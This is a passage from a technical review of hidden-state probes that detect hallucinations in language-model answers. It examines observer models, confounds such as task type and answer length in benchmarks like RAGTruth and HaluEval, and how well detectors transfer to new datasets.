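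The probe also needs some limit on how closely it can fit its training data. With the default settings and no reduction to 512 directions, the probe on Qwen2.5 14B reached an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training answers but only 0.801 on the test set. The reduction raised the test score to 0.894. A well-chosen L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, worked just as well on the full vectors, giving 0.886 to 0.900 across the four observers, so the probe needs only one of the two methods.

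The type of label matters as well. Rathmayr and colleagues trained other probes on question-answering data without source passages, labeled by whether each answer was correct. These probes scored only 0.642 to 0.723 on RAGTruth, despite having at least 6.6 times as many training examples. Other settings also differed, including the layer and the numeric precision, so the labels don't explain the whole gap. The gap is still consistent with the distinction between the two kinds of error, since a probe trained to detect factual errors wasn't trained to check an answer against a source.

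The probe works only with the observer, layer, numeric precision and prompt template it was fitted with. During development, Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally fitted probes at one precision and ran them at another, which lowered AUROC by between 0.02 and 0.16. A drop of 0.16 would erase much of the probe's advantage over guessing. They did not test the finished probes on compressed observers.

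These ties are easier to manage than a tie to the generator. The operator can keep the observer fixed for years, while the provider of a closed model may change it at any time. A new observer needs a new probe but no new labels, because the labels apply to the text. Computing the new hidden states takes less than an hour per model on an A100. An unfamiliar architecture also requires a search for the best layer. New kinds of text are harder to handle, and without refitting, the probe's AUROC on HaluEval ranged from 0.64 to 0.94.

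### Other tests of observers

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) had already tested probing a separate model for factual errors, although Rathmayr and colleagues write that they know of no earlier work that does this. The detectors built by Obeso, Arditi and colleagues look for invented names, dates and citations in long answers written without a source. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the training answers using web search, and a human annotator agreed with its labels in 84% of 50 cases.

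For the cross-model test, Obeso and colleagues used LoRA probes, which are trained together with small additions to the model's weights so that the hidden states adapt to the task. They fitted one such detector on each of five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then ran every detector on text from all five. AUROC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model figure.

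Detectors built on larger models did better regardless of which model wrote the text, though they also had more trainable parameters. All five detectors did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model may state true facts that a smaller observer never learned and so cannot distinguish from fabrications. If so, observers may have more trouble detecting factual errors as the gap between open and closed models grows. Detection of faithfulness errors should suffer less, because the evidence is in the prompt.

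Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, also studied factual errors in long answers. A language model splits the answer into separate claims. The generator or a smaller open model then encodes each claim, and a probe classifies the resulting hidden state. Han and colleagues report that the probes generalise to other models' outputs when a smaller open model encodes the claims.

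Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried to find the exact token at which a hallucination begins. Using Mistral 7B's answers from RAGTruth, they compared Mistral's own hidden states with those of SmolLM2, an observer with only 1.7 billion parameters. Because such tokens are rare, they measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing scores 0.005 on this data. Surprisingly, the best result was higher with SmolLM2's states (0.242) than with Mistral's own (0.221).

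That lead is too small to support the title. The test set has only 57 such tokens, and Gupta and Buscaldi trained each classifier once, with a single random seed. The observer also led only with classifiers that enforce a valid order of labels, so that a token cannot be labeled as continuing a hallucination before one has begun. With the two simpler classifiers, Mistral's own states scored higher, 0.172 to 0.130 and 0.205 to 0.193. The much smaller observer seems to have come close to the generator on this task.

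### Does the generator have private knowledge of its errors?

Researchers once had reason to expect observers to do much worse. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) argued that hidden states contain features that a second model, seeing only the input and output, could not access directly or efficiently. The phrase "knows when it's lying" in the title of SAPLMA's paper suggests something similar.

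A model's hidden states depend only on the text and the model's weights, so rerunning the generator on the same prompt and answer reproduces them, apart from rounding. Any knowledge private to the generator must therefore come from its weights, for instance from how firmly it has memorised a fact. An observer model has different weights, so a probe on its hidden states can use only the text and what the observer itself has learned.

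The Grounding Probe's success means that any competent reader of the source and the answer can detect much of the signal for faithfulness errors. The probe may be comparing the two texts or picking up stylistic features that tend to accompany hallucination. Length is one such feature, with an AUROC of 0.664 by itself, but it explains little of the result. When Rathmayr and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the best probe still scored 0.881. They did not fit a probe on any generator's own states, so their experiments don't show how much accuracy is lost by using an observer model instead.

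Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, measured this difference directly, for factual questions and for mathematics. They gave a question to a target model and to other models, saved the hidden states at the question's last token, and trained probes to predict whether the target would answer correctly. The quantity of interest is

gap = AUROC(target's own states) − AUROC(best other model's states).

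On the full test sets, the gap was close to zero or negative for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For Gemma 2 9B it was about 0.02 on factual questions. None of the models had an advantage in mathematics.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was masking some private knowledge. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe could do well by using one model's chances of success to predict the other's. They then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On the factual questions in this subset, the target's own states did better by 0.015 to 0.034 averaged over layers, and by 0.03 to 0.08 at the best layer. The advantage grew towards the later layers, which fits the idea that it comes from recalling facts. There was still no advantage on mathematics questions.

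This is reasonable evidence that some private knowledge exists, but the amount is small. The reported figures imply that the target's own states had an AUROC of only about 0.53 to 0.59 on these questions, even at the best layer. The selection of questions also puts the other model at a disadvantage, because its own chance of success is now a misleading guide to the target's on every question. These probes were given only the question, whereas an observer normally reads the answer too.

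Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a model's statements about its own behaviour are more informative than another model's. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped to predict that behaviour more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. Neither paper tested hidden-state probes, so their results bear on hallucination detectors only indirectly.

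### Training on a model's own mistakes

One finding seems to favour the generator's own data. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model makes despite having the right answer. They found questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then changed the wording around each question. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate. Such errors occurred on 3% to 14% of the questions that a model had consistently answered correctly.

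*HACK* reports that a probe trained on the model's own errors detected them better than one trained on generic data, but it gives no figures for this comparison. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment of the same kind. Its generic data came from questions with a prepared correct answer and a wrong one that Mistral had invented on request. Classifiers trained on these pairs were always less accurate on the model's own errors than classifiers trained on such errors.

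In that experiment, however, both classifiers read the same model's hidden states and differed only in their training examples. The result is therefore evidence about which mistakes a probe should learn from, not about which model's hidden states it should read. An observer can learn from a particular generator's mistakes too, if someone labels that generator's answers.

The mistakes used for training don't always have to come from the generator under test, either. Obeso and colleagues trained a detector for Mistral Small 24B on answers written by Llama 3.1 8B, and its AUROC was within 0.02 of that of a detector trained on Mistral's own answers. Llama's answers may have worked better than invented wrong answers because a model had written them freely.

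*HACK* also found that when two models both had the knowledge to answer a set of questions, they mostly got different ones wrong. The Jaccard similarity of their errors (the overlap divided by the union) was only 0.09 to 0.16. An observer that has learned about Greenland's polar bear could therefore often identify "Arctic fox" as false without access to the model that wrote it.

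## How much of a reported benchmark score comes from detecting hallucination?

A high AUROC doesn't show what information a detector used. If the hallucinated answers in a benchmark are also longer, or mostly come from one kind of task, a detector can score well by recognising length or task. Such a score poorly predicts performance on other data, where long answers may be free of hallucination.

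### Task type in RAGTruth

Models hallucinate far more on some RAGTruth tasks than on others. In the test set, 123 of Llama 2 7B's 150 business descriptions (the data-to-text task) contain a hallucination, compared with 52 of its 150 answers to questions and 51 of its 150 summaries. These counts follow from the precision that Dubanowska and colleagues report for classifiers that flagged every answer.

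Dubanowska and colleagues examined how this imbalance affects ReDeEP, a detector that combines the model's attention to the retrieved text with a measure of how much the model's feedforward networks contribute. ReDeEP's developers had evaluated it only on the three tasks combined. The table gives its AUROC on the combined tasks and on each task separately.

| Generator | Data-to-text | Question answering | Summaries | All tasks together | Rule: flag all data-to-text |
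|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.395 | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.732 | 0.712 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.668 | 0.650 | 0.534 | 0.818 | 0.809 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.508 | 0.597 | 0.559 | 0.753 | 0.708 |

On all three models, ReDeEP scores higher on the whole test set than on any single task. On Llama 2 7B's data-to-text answers it even ranks them backwards. The last column comes from a rule that gives every data-to-text answer a score of 1 and every other answer a score of 0, without reading any of them. It comes within 0.05 of ReDeEP each time. (For Llama 3 8B, the same paper elsewhere gives the rule 0.728.)

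The rule's score is easy to work out for Llama 2 7B. It flags 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers, a true-positive rate (TPR) of 0.544, and 27 of the 224 sound ones, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.121. A hallucinated answer outranks a sound one if the rule flags only the hallucinated one. The two tie if it flags both or neither. Counting ties as half gives

AUROC = TPR(1 − FPR) + ½[TPR·FPR + (1 − TPR)(1 − FPR)] = (1 + TPR − FPR)/2 = 0.712.

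The same counts explain how ReDeEP can reach 0.732 overall while doing so badly on each task. Pairing each hallucinated answer with each sound one gives 226 × 224 = 50,624 pairs, and only 27% of these come from the same task. Weighted by the number of pairs, ReDeEP's three task scores average 0.55. If all four figures come from the same detector scores, ReDeEP must rank about 80% of the cross-task pairs correctly. The rule ranks 79% of them correctly. On this model, then, ReDeEP's advantage over chance comes almost entirely from pairs that the task label alone ranks about as well.

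This doesn't prove that ReDeEP recognises the task itself, since attention may behave differently when a prompt contains structured data. But a trained probe could certainly learn to recognise the task. Every data-to-text prompt gives its data as JSON, a text format for named fields. Dubanowska and colleagues found that logistic regression on Llama 2 7B's last-layer hidden states identified those prompts with a perfect AUROC of 1.0. The published scores of SAPLMA and the semantic entropy probe on Llama 2 7B's answers are 0.704 and 0.714, almost the same as the rule's.

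Some signal remains within each task. The same group's logistic regression probe scored 0.69 on Llama 2 7B's answers to questions, 0.66 on data-to-text and 0.64 on summaries, compared with 0.80 overall. The true figures may be higher. In most of their results for such probes, the AUROC equals the recall to three or four digits, which would happen if they calculated the AUROC from yes-or-no predictions. The formula above would then apply, and the AUROC would be the average recall on the two classes. This calculation ignores the ranking among flagged answers and among unflagged ones, which usually lowers the score.

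The problem arises when later studies publish only a total across tasks. It is not a fault in RAGTruth, because Niu and colleagues reported their own detection results for each task.

### Prepared answers

When a benchmark pairs a prepared right answer with a prepared wrong one, the two may differ in style, so a detector could use another shortcut and tell them apart by style alone. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tried to measure this effect by testing 22 detection methods on six datasets, mostly with Llama 3.3 70B. They classify four of the datasets, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, as having both answers in the prompt.

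Their control uses no hidden states at all. It represents each answer by its words, giving rare words more weight (a method called TF-IDF), and calculates

score = cos(tfidf(wrong answer), tfidf(reference answer)).

The control reaches an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal dataset, 0.71 on the medical dataset MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that a detector whose AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's is detecting the same differences in wording.

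That conclusion is too strong, because the control compares the wrong answer with the reference, which is not available to a deployed detector. When the correct answer is itself the reference, it matches perfectly, so any wrong answer with different words scores lower. The 0.98 therefore shows mainly that HaluEval's right and wrong answers use different words. A probe could make the same comparison only if the experimenter included the reference in the prompt, which HaluEval doesn't require. Two methods can also reach the same AUROC by different means. A fairer control would be a classifier trained on the text of single answers, without the reference, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu do not report one.

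They have better evidence from their own probe, DRIFT, which measures how hidden states change between layers. DRIFT averages the answer's hidden states at four depths, from 60% to 85% of the way through the model. For each of the six pairs of depths, it takes the difference between the two averages, the length of that difference, and the cosine between the two averages. With Llama 3.3 70B, this gives 6 × 8,194 = 49,164 numbers per answer, on which they train a logistic regression. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval's prepared answers, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the questions.

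A drop of 0.34 is hard to explain without some shortcut in the prepared answers, but it is less clear how much of the drop the shortcut accounts for. The model's own mistakes may also be harder to detect than ChatGPT's deliberate ones, and the paper doesn't explain who labelled the new answers. Detectors can also score above 0.62 on free answers to these questions. In OpenHalDet, where the tested model wrote every answer, Li and colleagues report 0.80 for SAPLMA with the same Llama 3.3 70B on HaluEval's questions.

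The shortcut also doesn't help every probe. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, SAPLMA scored only 0.54 on the prepared HaluEval answers, even though they trained it on the same labels as DRIFT. SAPLMA uses only the last token's hidden state, while DRIFT averages over the answer. This might matter if correct and hallucinated answers differ in wording throughout, but nobody has tested it.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's most encouraging result needs the same scepticism that they apply to HaluEval. SAPLMA and DRIFT both reach 0.91 on HaluBench. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat HaluBench as freely generated text, but in four of its six sources the wrong answers are GPT-4o's edits of correct ones, and a fifth source is HaluEval. The text-similarity control scores 0.77 on HaluBench, well above chance. The best method there also does about as well with 20 training examples as with 400, which suggests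 a large and simple difference between correct and wrong answers. That difference could come from hallucination or from the way GPT-4o edits text.

### Length, tasks and generators

A detector could plausibly use answer length as a shortcut on RAGTruth, because a longer answer has more room for an unsupported claim. Rathmayr and colleagues found that length predicts hallucination best in question answering, where length alone has an AUROC of 0.712, and hardly at all in summaries (0.515) and data-to-text (0.482). Across all tasks, length alone has an AUROC of 0.664, but it explains little of the Grounding Probe's score.

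Differences in hallucination rates between tasks and between generators matter more. With the largest observer, the Grounding Probe's score falls from 0.894 to 0.859 when averaged over the three tasks, and averaging over the six generators gives almost the same result. Each average removes only one of the two differences, because the score for a single task still mixes generators, and vice versa.

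For each of the six generators, Dubanowska and colleagues ran the rule that flags every data-to-text answer. Comparing the probe with this rule shows how much the task contributes to the score within each generator.

| Generator | Rule: flag all data-to-text | Grounding Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.776 | 0.811 | 0.035 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.762 | 0.824 | 0.062 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.712 | 0.842 | 0.130 |
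| Llama 2 70B | 0.759 | 0.865 | 0.106 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.727 | 0.886 | 0.159 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.809 | 0.916 | 0.107 |
| Average | 0.757 | 0.857 | 0.100 |

The probe scores higher every time, so it does more than recognise the task. On GPT-4, however, its lead is only 0.035. The figures imply that 35 of the 42 hallucinated answers there are data-to-text, and with so few cases the lead could easily be due to chance.

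The two papers' figures can also be used to calculate what a rule could score on the whole test set without reading any answers. Flagging data-to-text gives about 0.72. A rule that also used which model wrote each answer, and ranked the resulting 12 groups by their hallucination rates, would reach about 0.84. The Grounding Probe's 0.894 is well above the 0.5 expected from random guessing, but only about 0.05 above this rule.

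The probe isn't told the generator's name, so it would have to recognise each model's style. Nobody has tested how well it does this. Rathmayr and colleagues do not report the average AUROC over all 18 combinations of task and generator, which would be the cleanest measure because it would remove the differences between tasks and between generators.

### Chance level or nearly 0.9?

The confounds explain why a score on RAGTruth may be too high, but not why Hussain and Kantarcioglu found almost no signal there. They measured scores of 0.46 for SAPLMA and 0.47 for DRIFT, and they describe RAGTruth as an unsolved benchmark for detectors that use a model's internals. The table compares their set-up with the two that gave much better results.

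| | Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Li and colleagues | Rathmayr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | SAPLMA and DRIFT | SAPLMA | Grounding Probe |
| AUROC | 0.46 and 0.47 | 0.70 to 0.78 | 0.88 to 0.89 |
| Training answers | 400 | 60% of an unstated total | 15,090 |
| Labels | RAGTruth's annotators | GPT-4o-mini | RAGTruth's annotators |
| Layers | Upper | Last | Middle |
| Model weights | 4-bit | Not stated | 16-bit |

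Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results are uncertain because their paper reports inconsistent scores. The text gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57 for all methods on RAGTruth, but the results table lists 0.39 for PRISM and 0.78 for a probe on the variance among ten sampled answers. If the 0.78 is right, the claim that no method beats chance is wrong. DRIFT's score on HaluEval's prepared answers is 0.96, 0.91 or 0.64 depending on the table, and its score on MedHallu is given as both 0.55 and 0.89. A diagram shows the text-similarity control scoring about 0.50 on freely generated data, but the only such dataset for which they report a specific score is HaluBench, at 0.77.

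If the chance-level scores are right, the small test set cannot explain them. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested on 100 of their 500 RAGTruth answers, so random variation could move an AUROC by about 0.12 in either direction, which is too little to lower it from 0.70 to 0.46.

The small training set is a better candidate explanation. DRIFT has more than 100 features for every training answer, and even SAPLMA has about 20. Rathmayr and colleagues got only 0.73 to 0.80 when they cross-validated on 5,000 answers, although those runs differ from their final test in other ways too. But 400 examples were plenty on HaluBench, so that number would have to be enough for the differences in HaluBench and too small for the subtler ones in RAGTruth. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by fitting the Grounding Probe on 400 answers.

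A small training set would do more damage if regularisation, the penalty on large weights, were too weak. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write in one place that they tuned the penalty by cross-validation and in another that they left it at the default. But when Rathmayr and colleagues used the default with their full training set, even their worst probe scored 0.79. Weak regularisation could therefore explain the gap only in combination with the lack of data, and nobody has tested that combination either.

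Compressing the model to 4 bits probably matters less. The losses that Rathmayr and colleagues saw came from fitting a probe at one precision and using it at another, whereas Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 4-bit weights for both. The same compressed model also gave 0.91 on HaluBench. Compression could still weaken the particular signal a probe needs on RAGTruth, but no one has tested this by running the same probe there at both precisions.

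The choice of hidden states doesn't look decisive. Averaging over the answer's tokens helped the Grounding Probe a great deal, but DRIFT averages too and did no better than SAPLMA. DRIFT also uses somewhat higher layers than the Grounding Probe, but Rathmayr and colleagues lost at most 0.08 when they moved up to the final layer.

Differences in labels can't easily explain the gap between the lowest and highest scores, because both groups used the judgments of RAGTruth's annotators. Those judgments apply only to the original answers, so Llama 3.3 70B was reading answers that other models wrote, much like the models behind the Grounding Probe. In Li and colleagues' tests, each model wrote new answers and GPT-4o-mini labelled them. Their SAPLMA scores may therefore reflect errors of a different kind, or errors that are easier to find.

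The mix of tasks could explain part of the difference between SAPLMA's scores. Dubanowska and colleagues ran SAPLMA on Llama 2 7B's answers and got 0.75 overall but only 0.55 to 0.60 on individual tasks. Li and colleagues report no separate scores for the three tasks, so task type may account for much of their 0.70 to 0.78. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their RAGTruth sample as "news/QA", with no mention of business descriptions. If they left out data-to-text, its high hallucination rate could not have raised their probes' scores, and we would expect a SAPLMA score somewhat above 0.5.

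If the sample did include data-to-text, the chance-level scores are harder to believe. Recognising JSON is easy, and a probe that learned only to do that should reach about 0.7. A chance-level score would then point to a problem in the experiment, such as severe overfitting or labels attached to the wrong answers. Whether or not the sample included data-to-text, that doesn't explain why the scores are so far below those of the Grounding Probe, which scores 0.858 on question answering and 0.838 on summaries with its largest observer.

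On balance, the chance-level result is the outlier. Dubanowska and colleagues, who are sceptical of these detectors, still found a modest signal within each task using only one generator's answers and the last token's hidden state. Rathmayr and colleagues found a stronger signal using about six times as many training answers and an average over tokens, though differences between generators still raise their single-task scores. RAGTruth clearly contains a signal that a probe can learn, but its real strength is probably below the published 0.894. Fitting the Grounding Probe on random subsets of 400, 2,500 and 15,090 answers, and scoring each task and generator separately, would settle most of the dispute with little effort.

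## How well do detectors work on datasets they were not trained on?

Most of the scores so far come from detectors trained and tested on the same dataset. In practice, users ask about new subjects, developers reword the prompt, and a question-answering service may start writing summaries. Researchers simulate such changes by training a detector on one dataset and testing it on another. Some detectors perform just as well on the new dataset, while others tend to rate hallucinated answers as more reliable than correct ones.

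### What can change

The mildest change is to the wording of the prompt. Simhi and colleagues put four kinds of wording around the same TriviaQA questions, including an instruction to be truthful and a story about two students taking a test. They trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B's errors under one wording and tested it under the others. It performed within 5% of a probe trained on the wording being tested. The model made fairly different mistakes under each wording (Jaccard similarity of 0.29 to 0.47), so the probe hadn't only learned one fixed set of errors. This is encouraging for anyone who edits a system prompt, but the type of question and the labelling rule stayed the same.

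A new dataset for the same task changes the questions. A new task also changes the form of the answers and what counts as a mistake. Where the mistakes come from can change too, for example when a detector trained on prepared wrong answers has to judge answers that a model generated itself. Many tests combine several of these changes. For example, moving from RAGTruth to HaluEval brings new source texts, a dialogue task and wrong answers that ChatGPT was asked to write.

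Some of the newest evidence comes from detectors that use "hallucination neurons". A neuron here is one of the thousands of intermediate numbers that the feedforward network in each layer computes. The detector is a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, so it typically uses fewer than 0.1% of the neurons. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) trained these detectors in six domains and tested each one in all six, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) ran a smaller version of this test on three question-answering datasets.

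Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) studied a different detector in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*. PEP inserts a few trainable vectors into the model's input and trains them together with a linear probe to make the hidden states easier to classify.

### The results together

A detector's AUROC can drop between two datasets because the detector transfers badly or because the second dataset is harder. Dubanowska and colleagues' logistic regression probe for Llama 2 7B scored 0.80 on RAGTruth, where it was trained, and 0.51 on SQuAD. But a probe trained on SQuAD scored only 0.69 there, so poor transfer accounts for about 0.17 of the roughly 0.28 drop.

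Where possible, the in-domain column in the table below gives the score of a detector trained on the test dataset. An asterisk marks a score on held-out answers from the detector's own training dataset instead. Where the table lists the training data as "one of" several datasets and gives a single number, that number is an average.

| Source and detector | Training data | Test data | In-domain AUROC | Transfer AUROC |
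|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: ICR Probe | One of four question-answering datasets | Another of the four | 0.73 to 0.84 | At least 0.66 |
| Cavus and colleagues: neurons | One of TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open | Another of the three | 0.63 to 0.97 | Above 0.5 |
| Obeso and colleagues: linear probe | Long answers and trivia | HealthBench | 0.85 to 0.87* | 0.86 to 0.87 |
| Obeso and colleagues: linear probe | Long answers and trivia | MATH | 0.85 to 0.87* | 0.85 to 0.86 |
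| Dubanowska and colleagues: logistic regression | RAGTruth | SQuAD | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Dubanowska and colleagues: SAPLMA | RAGTruth | SQuAD | 0.75* | 0.55 |
| Dubanowska and colleagues: logistic regression | SQuAD | RAGTruth | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Dubanowska and colleagues: logistic regression | One of RAGTruth's three tasks | Another of the three | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Dubanowska and colleagues: SAPLMA | One of RAGTruth's three tasks | Another of the three | 0.56 | 0.55 |
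| Dubanowska and colleagues: ReDeEP | RAGTruth (settings only) | Dolly | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi: neurons | One of six domains | Another of the six | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Mrykhin and Malykh: linear probe | Two of TriviaQA, GSM8K and MedQA | The third | – | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| Mrykhin and Malykh: PEP | Two of TriviaQA, GSM8K and MedQA | The third | – | 0.52 to 0.63 |
| Rathmayr and colleagues: Grounding Probe | RAGTruth | HaluEval questions | 0.86 to 0.87* | 0.84 to 0.94 |
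| Rathmayr and colleagues: Grounding Probe | RAGTruth | HaluEval dialogue | – | 0.68 to 0.80 |
| Rathmayr and colleagues: Grounding Probe | RAGTruth | HaluEval summaries | 0.77 to 0.84* | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| Rathmayr and colleagues: observer probe | Questions without sources | RAGTruth | 0.88 to 0.89 | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu: DRIFT | One of six datasets | Another of the six | 0.56 | 0.50 |

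### From one question-answering dataset to another

ICR Probe is one of the better detectors at transferring to new datasets, at least in its developers' own test. Zhang and colleagues trained it on each of HaluEval, SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA and tested it on the others. Its AUROC fell by 8.6% on average, compared with 10.2% for SAPLMA and 11.7% for semantic entropy probes. The shift between these datasets is fairly mild, because all four ask for short factual answers and HaluEval took its question-answering items from HotpotQA.

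Two discrepancies with other work make this result harder to accept. Kossen and colleagues found that semantic entropy probes transfer better than probes trained on correctness, but in this transfer test they lost more than SAPLMA did. ICR Probe scored only 0.59 to 0.61 in OpenHalDet even when its training and test data matched, which is below the minimum of 0.66 that Zhang and colleagues report on unseen datasets. An independent group would need to repeat the transfer test before anyone could rely on the result.

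Cavus and colleagues report that their neuron classifiers for Gemma 3 4B beat chance whenever they were trained on one of TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open (questions from web searches) and tested on another. It probably helped that they removed borderline cases by sampling ten answers to each question and keeping only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time.

The classifiers for BioASQ and NQ-Open had no neurons in common, yet each beat chance on the other's data. This is possible because many neurons carry similar information. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron the classifier had left out. Even refitting on resampled data from one dataset often selected different neurons. Finding different neurons for each dataset is therefore weak evidence that hallucination works differently in each, and transfer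 scores are more informative.

The best result for factual errors comes from Obeso and colleagues. They trained probes to find invented names, dates and other details, mostly in long answers, then tested them on long answers to medical prompts from HealthBench. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.856 on HealthBench and 0.854 on its usual test set. For Llama 3.3 70B, the scores were 0.873 and 0.867. The subject and prompts were new, but each probe still had to find wrong details in long answers from the same model.

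Transfer between long and short answers was less even. Linear probes trained only on long answers scored within 0.05 of probes trained on TriviaQA when both were tested on trivia questions. On long answers, probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 below those trained on long answers, regardless of how many training examples they had. Short answers are much easier to label, so this gap is a problem for anyone who wants to train probes on trivia and use them to monitor long answers.

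The probes transferred much worse between RAGTruth and SQuAD. Both datasets contain questions that a model should answer from a passage, but even probes trained only on RAGTruth's question-answering task scored close to 0.5 on SQuAD. Rathmayr and colleagues also mention a sharp drop in performance across datasets for HalluRAG, an earlier set of classifiers for retrieval-augmented generation.

Dubanowska and colleagues list ReDeEP's AUROC of 0.516 on SQuAD among their transfer results, but ReDeEP got exactly the same score in their ordinary SQuAD evaluation. The score therefore shows that ReDeEP works poorly on SQuAD, not that transfer reduced its accuracy.

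### From one task to another

Vaddi and Vaddi tested classifiers on six very different domains: trivia, legal holdings, financial sentiment, school science, moral judgment and vulnerable code. They counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, including a misjudged sentiment. Average AUROC fell from 0.783 within a domain to 0.563 across domains. Random guessing scores 0.5, so the margin over chance fell from 0.283 to 0.063, a loss of 78%. They report the loss as 28%, measured from zero.

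Code lowers the averages slightly, because the classifiers barely worked on it even when trained on it (0.585). Without code, the averages are 0.82 within domains and 0.59 across them. Transfer was best between law and science, at 0.70 in one direction and 0.72 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both domains need structured reasoning, but both datasets are also multiple choice, so the shared answer format could explain the result just as well.

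Some classifiers ranked answers backwards in their new domain. Nemotron 4B's classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral judgments, and only 0.56 on code itself. Reversing its scores on moral judgments would give 0.79, but an operator couldn't know to do that without labelled answers from the new domain. These values are uncertain because each test used between 26 and 264 answers.

Training on more than one dataset doesn't necessarily help. Mrykhin and Malykh trained detectors for Gemma 3 12B on two of three datasets, which covered trivia, school mathematics (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA), and tested them on the third. The linear probe scored between 0.51 and 0.57. PEP scored higher than the linear probe on trivia (0.63 versus 0.55) but lower on mathematics (0.52 versus 0.57). In in-domain tests with Qwen3 models, PEP had beaten the linear probe in eight of nine comparisons,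 by up to 0.11. PEP's extra parameters seem to have fitted much that was specific to the training data.

Obeso and colleagues obtained a very different result on mathematics. Their linear probes were trained without mathematical data, yet on problems from the MATH dataset they scored 0.845 with the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.864 with the 70-billion-parameter one. The two studies used different models, training answers and scoring rules, so testing both detectors on the same problems would be useful.

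Obeso and colleagues gave each solution the score of its highest-scoring token, so longer solutions had more chances of a high score. Hard problems tend to need longer solutions and to produce more mistakes, so length might account for part of the result. Comparing the probe with a predictor that uses only length would show whether it does.

Chance is also a lenient standard for a transferred probe, because an operator could instead use a method that needs no training. Orgad and colleagues made this point in 2024. Their probes often beat chance on unfamiliar datasets, but mostly did no better than a score computed from the token probabilities. On MATH, the linear probes of Obeso and colleagues did beat perplexity, which scored 0.71 and 0.78 on the two models. Compared with semantic entropy, the probe scored slightly lower on the smaller model (0.845 to 0.852) and higher on the larger one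 (0.864 to 0.793).

SAPLMA hardly worked on RAGTruth, even on the task it was trained on. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained it on one task at a time, it averaged 0.56 on that task and 0.55 on the other two. The small drop therefore doesn't show that it transfers well.

### Between prepared and freely written answers

SAPLMA lost accuracy when Azaria and Mitchell tested it on model-written statements instead of prepared ones. Rathmayr and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction, by training the Grounding Probe on RAGTruth's freely written answers and running it on HaluEval's prepared ones without further training.

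Three of the four observers scored higher on HaluEval's questions than on RAGTruth's. The probe could not have learned HaluEval's stylistic quirks from RAGTruth, so this is evidence of transfer. But HaluEval's wrong answers may also be easier to detect, because ChatGPT wrote them to be wrong. A score of 0.94 on them does not guarantee similar accuracy on a model's natural mistakes.

The probe did worse on dialogue, which RAGTruth doesn't contain. Its score also fell by 0.10 to 0.17 on summaries, even though a third of RAGTruth's test answers are summaries. Evidently, a detector can transfer poorly even between datasets that share a task.

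Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested DRIFT on every pairing of six datasets, four with prepared answers and two that they classify as freely generated. The average transfer score was 0.50 both within and between these groups, so the results don't support their conclusion that DRIFT transfers well within each group and collapses between them. Their example of good transfer within a group, from HaluEval to HaluBench at 0.725, crosses from one group to the other. HaluBench also contains items from HaluEval, which makes that transfer easier.

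A bigger problem with this experiment is that DRIFT scored below 0.5 on three of the six datasets even after training on them. A detector that fails on its own training dataset cannot show whether a working one would transfer, so the experiment is weak evidence against transfer in general.

### Detectors with settings instead of training

A detector that trains no classifier may still have settings that depend on the dataset. ReDeEP tunes how it combines its attention and feedforward scores separately for each dataset. Using Llama 3 8B, Dubanowska and colleagues applied the settings tuned for RAGTruth to Dolly, and vice versa. Both datasets contain answers based on supplied documents.

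On RAGTruth, using settings tuned for Dolly lowered the detector's AUROC only from 0.754 to 0.723. On Dolly, using settings tuned for RAGTruth lowered it from 0.622 to 0.501, which is no better than guessing. The size of the second drop is uncertain because the published recall and F1 figures are consistent with a Dolly test set containing only 38 hallucinated answers. Even an "unsupervised" detector can need labels to work on new data, because someone has to use labels to choose its settings.

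### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

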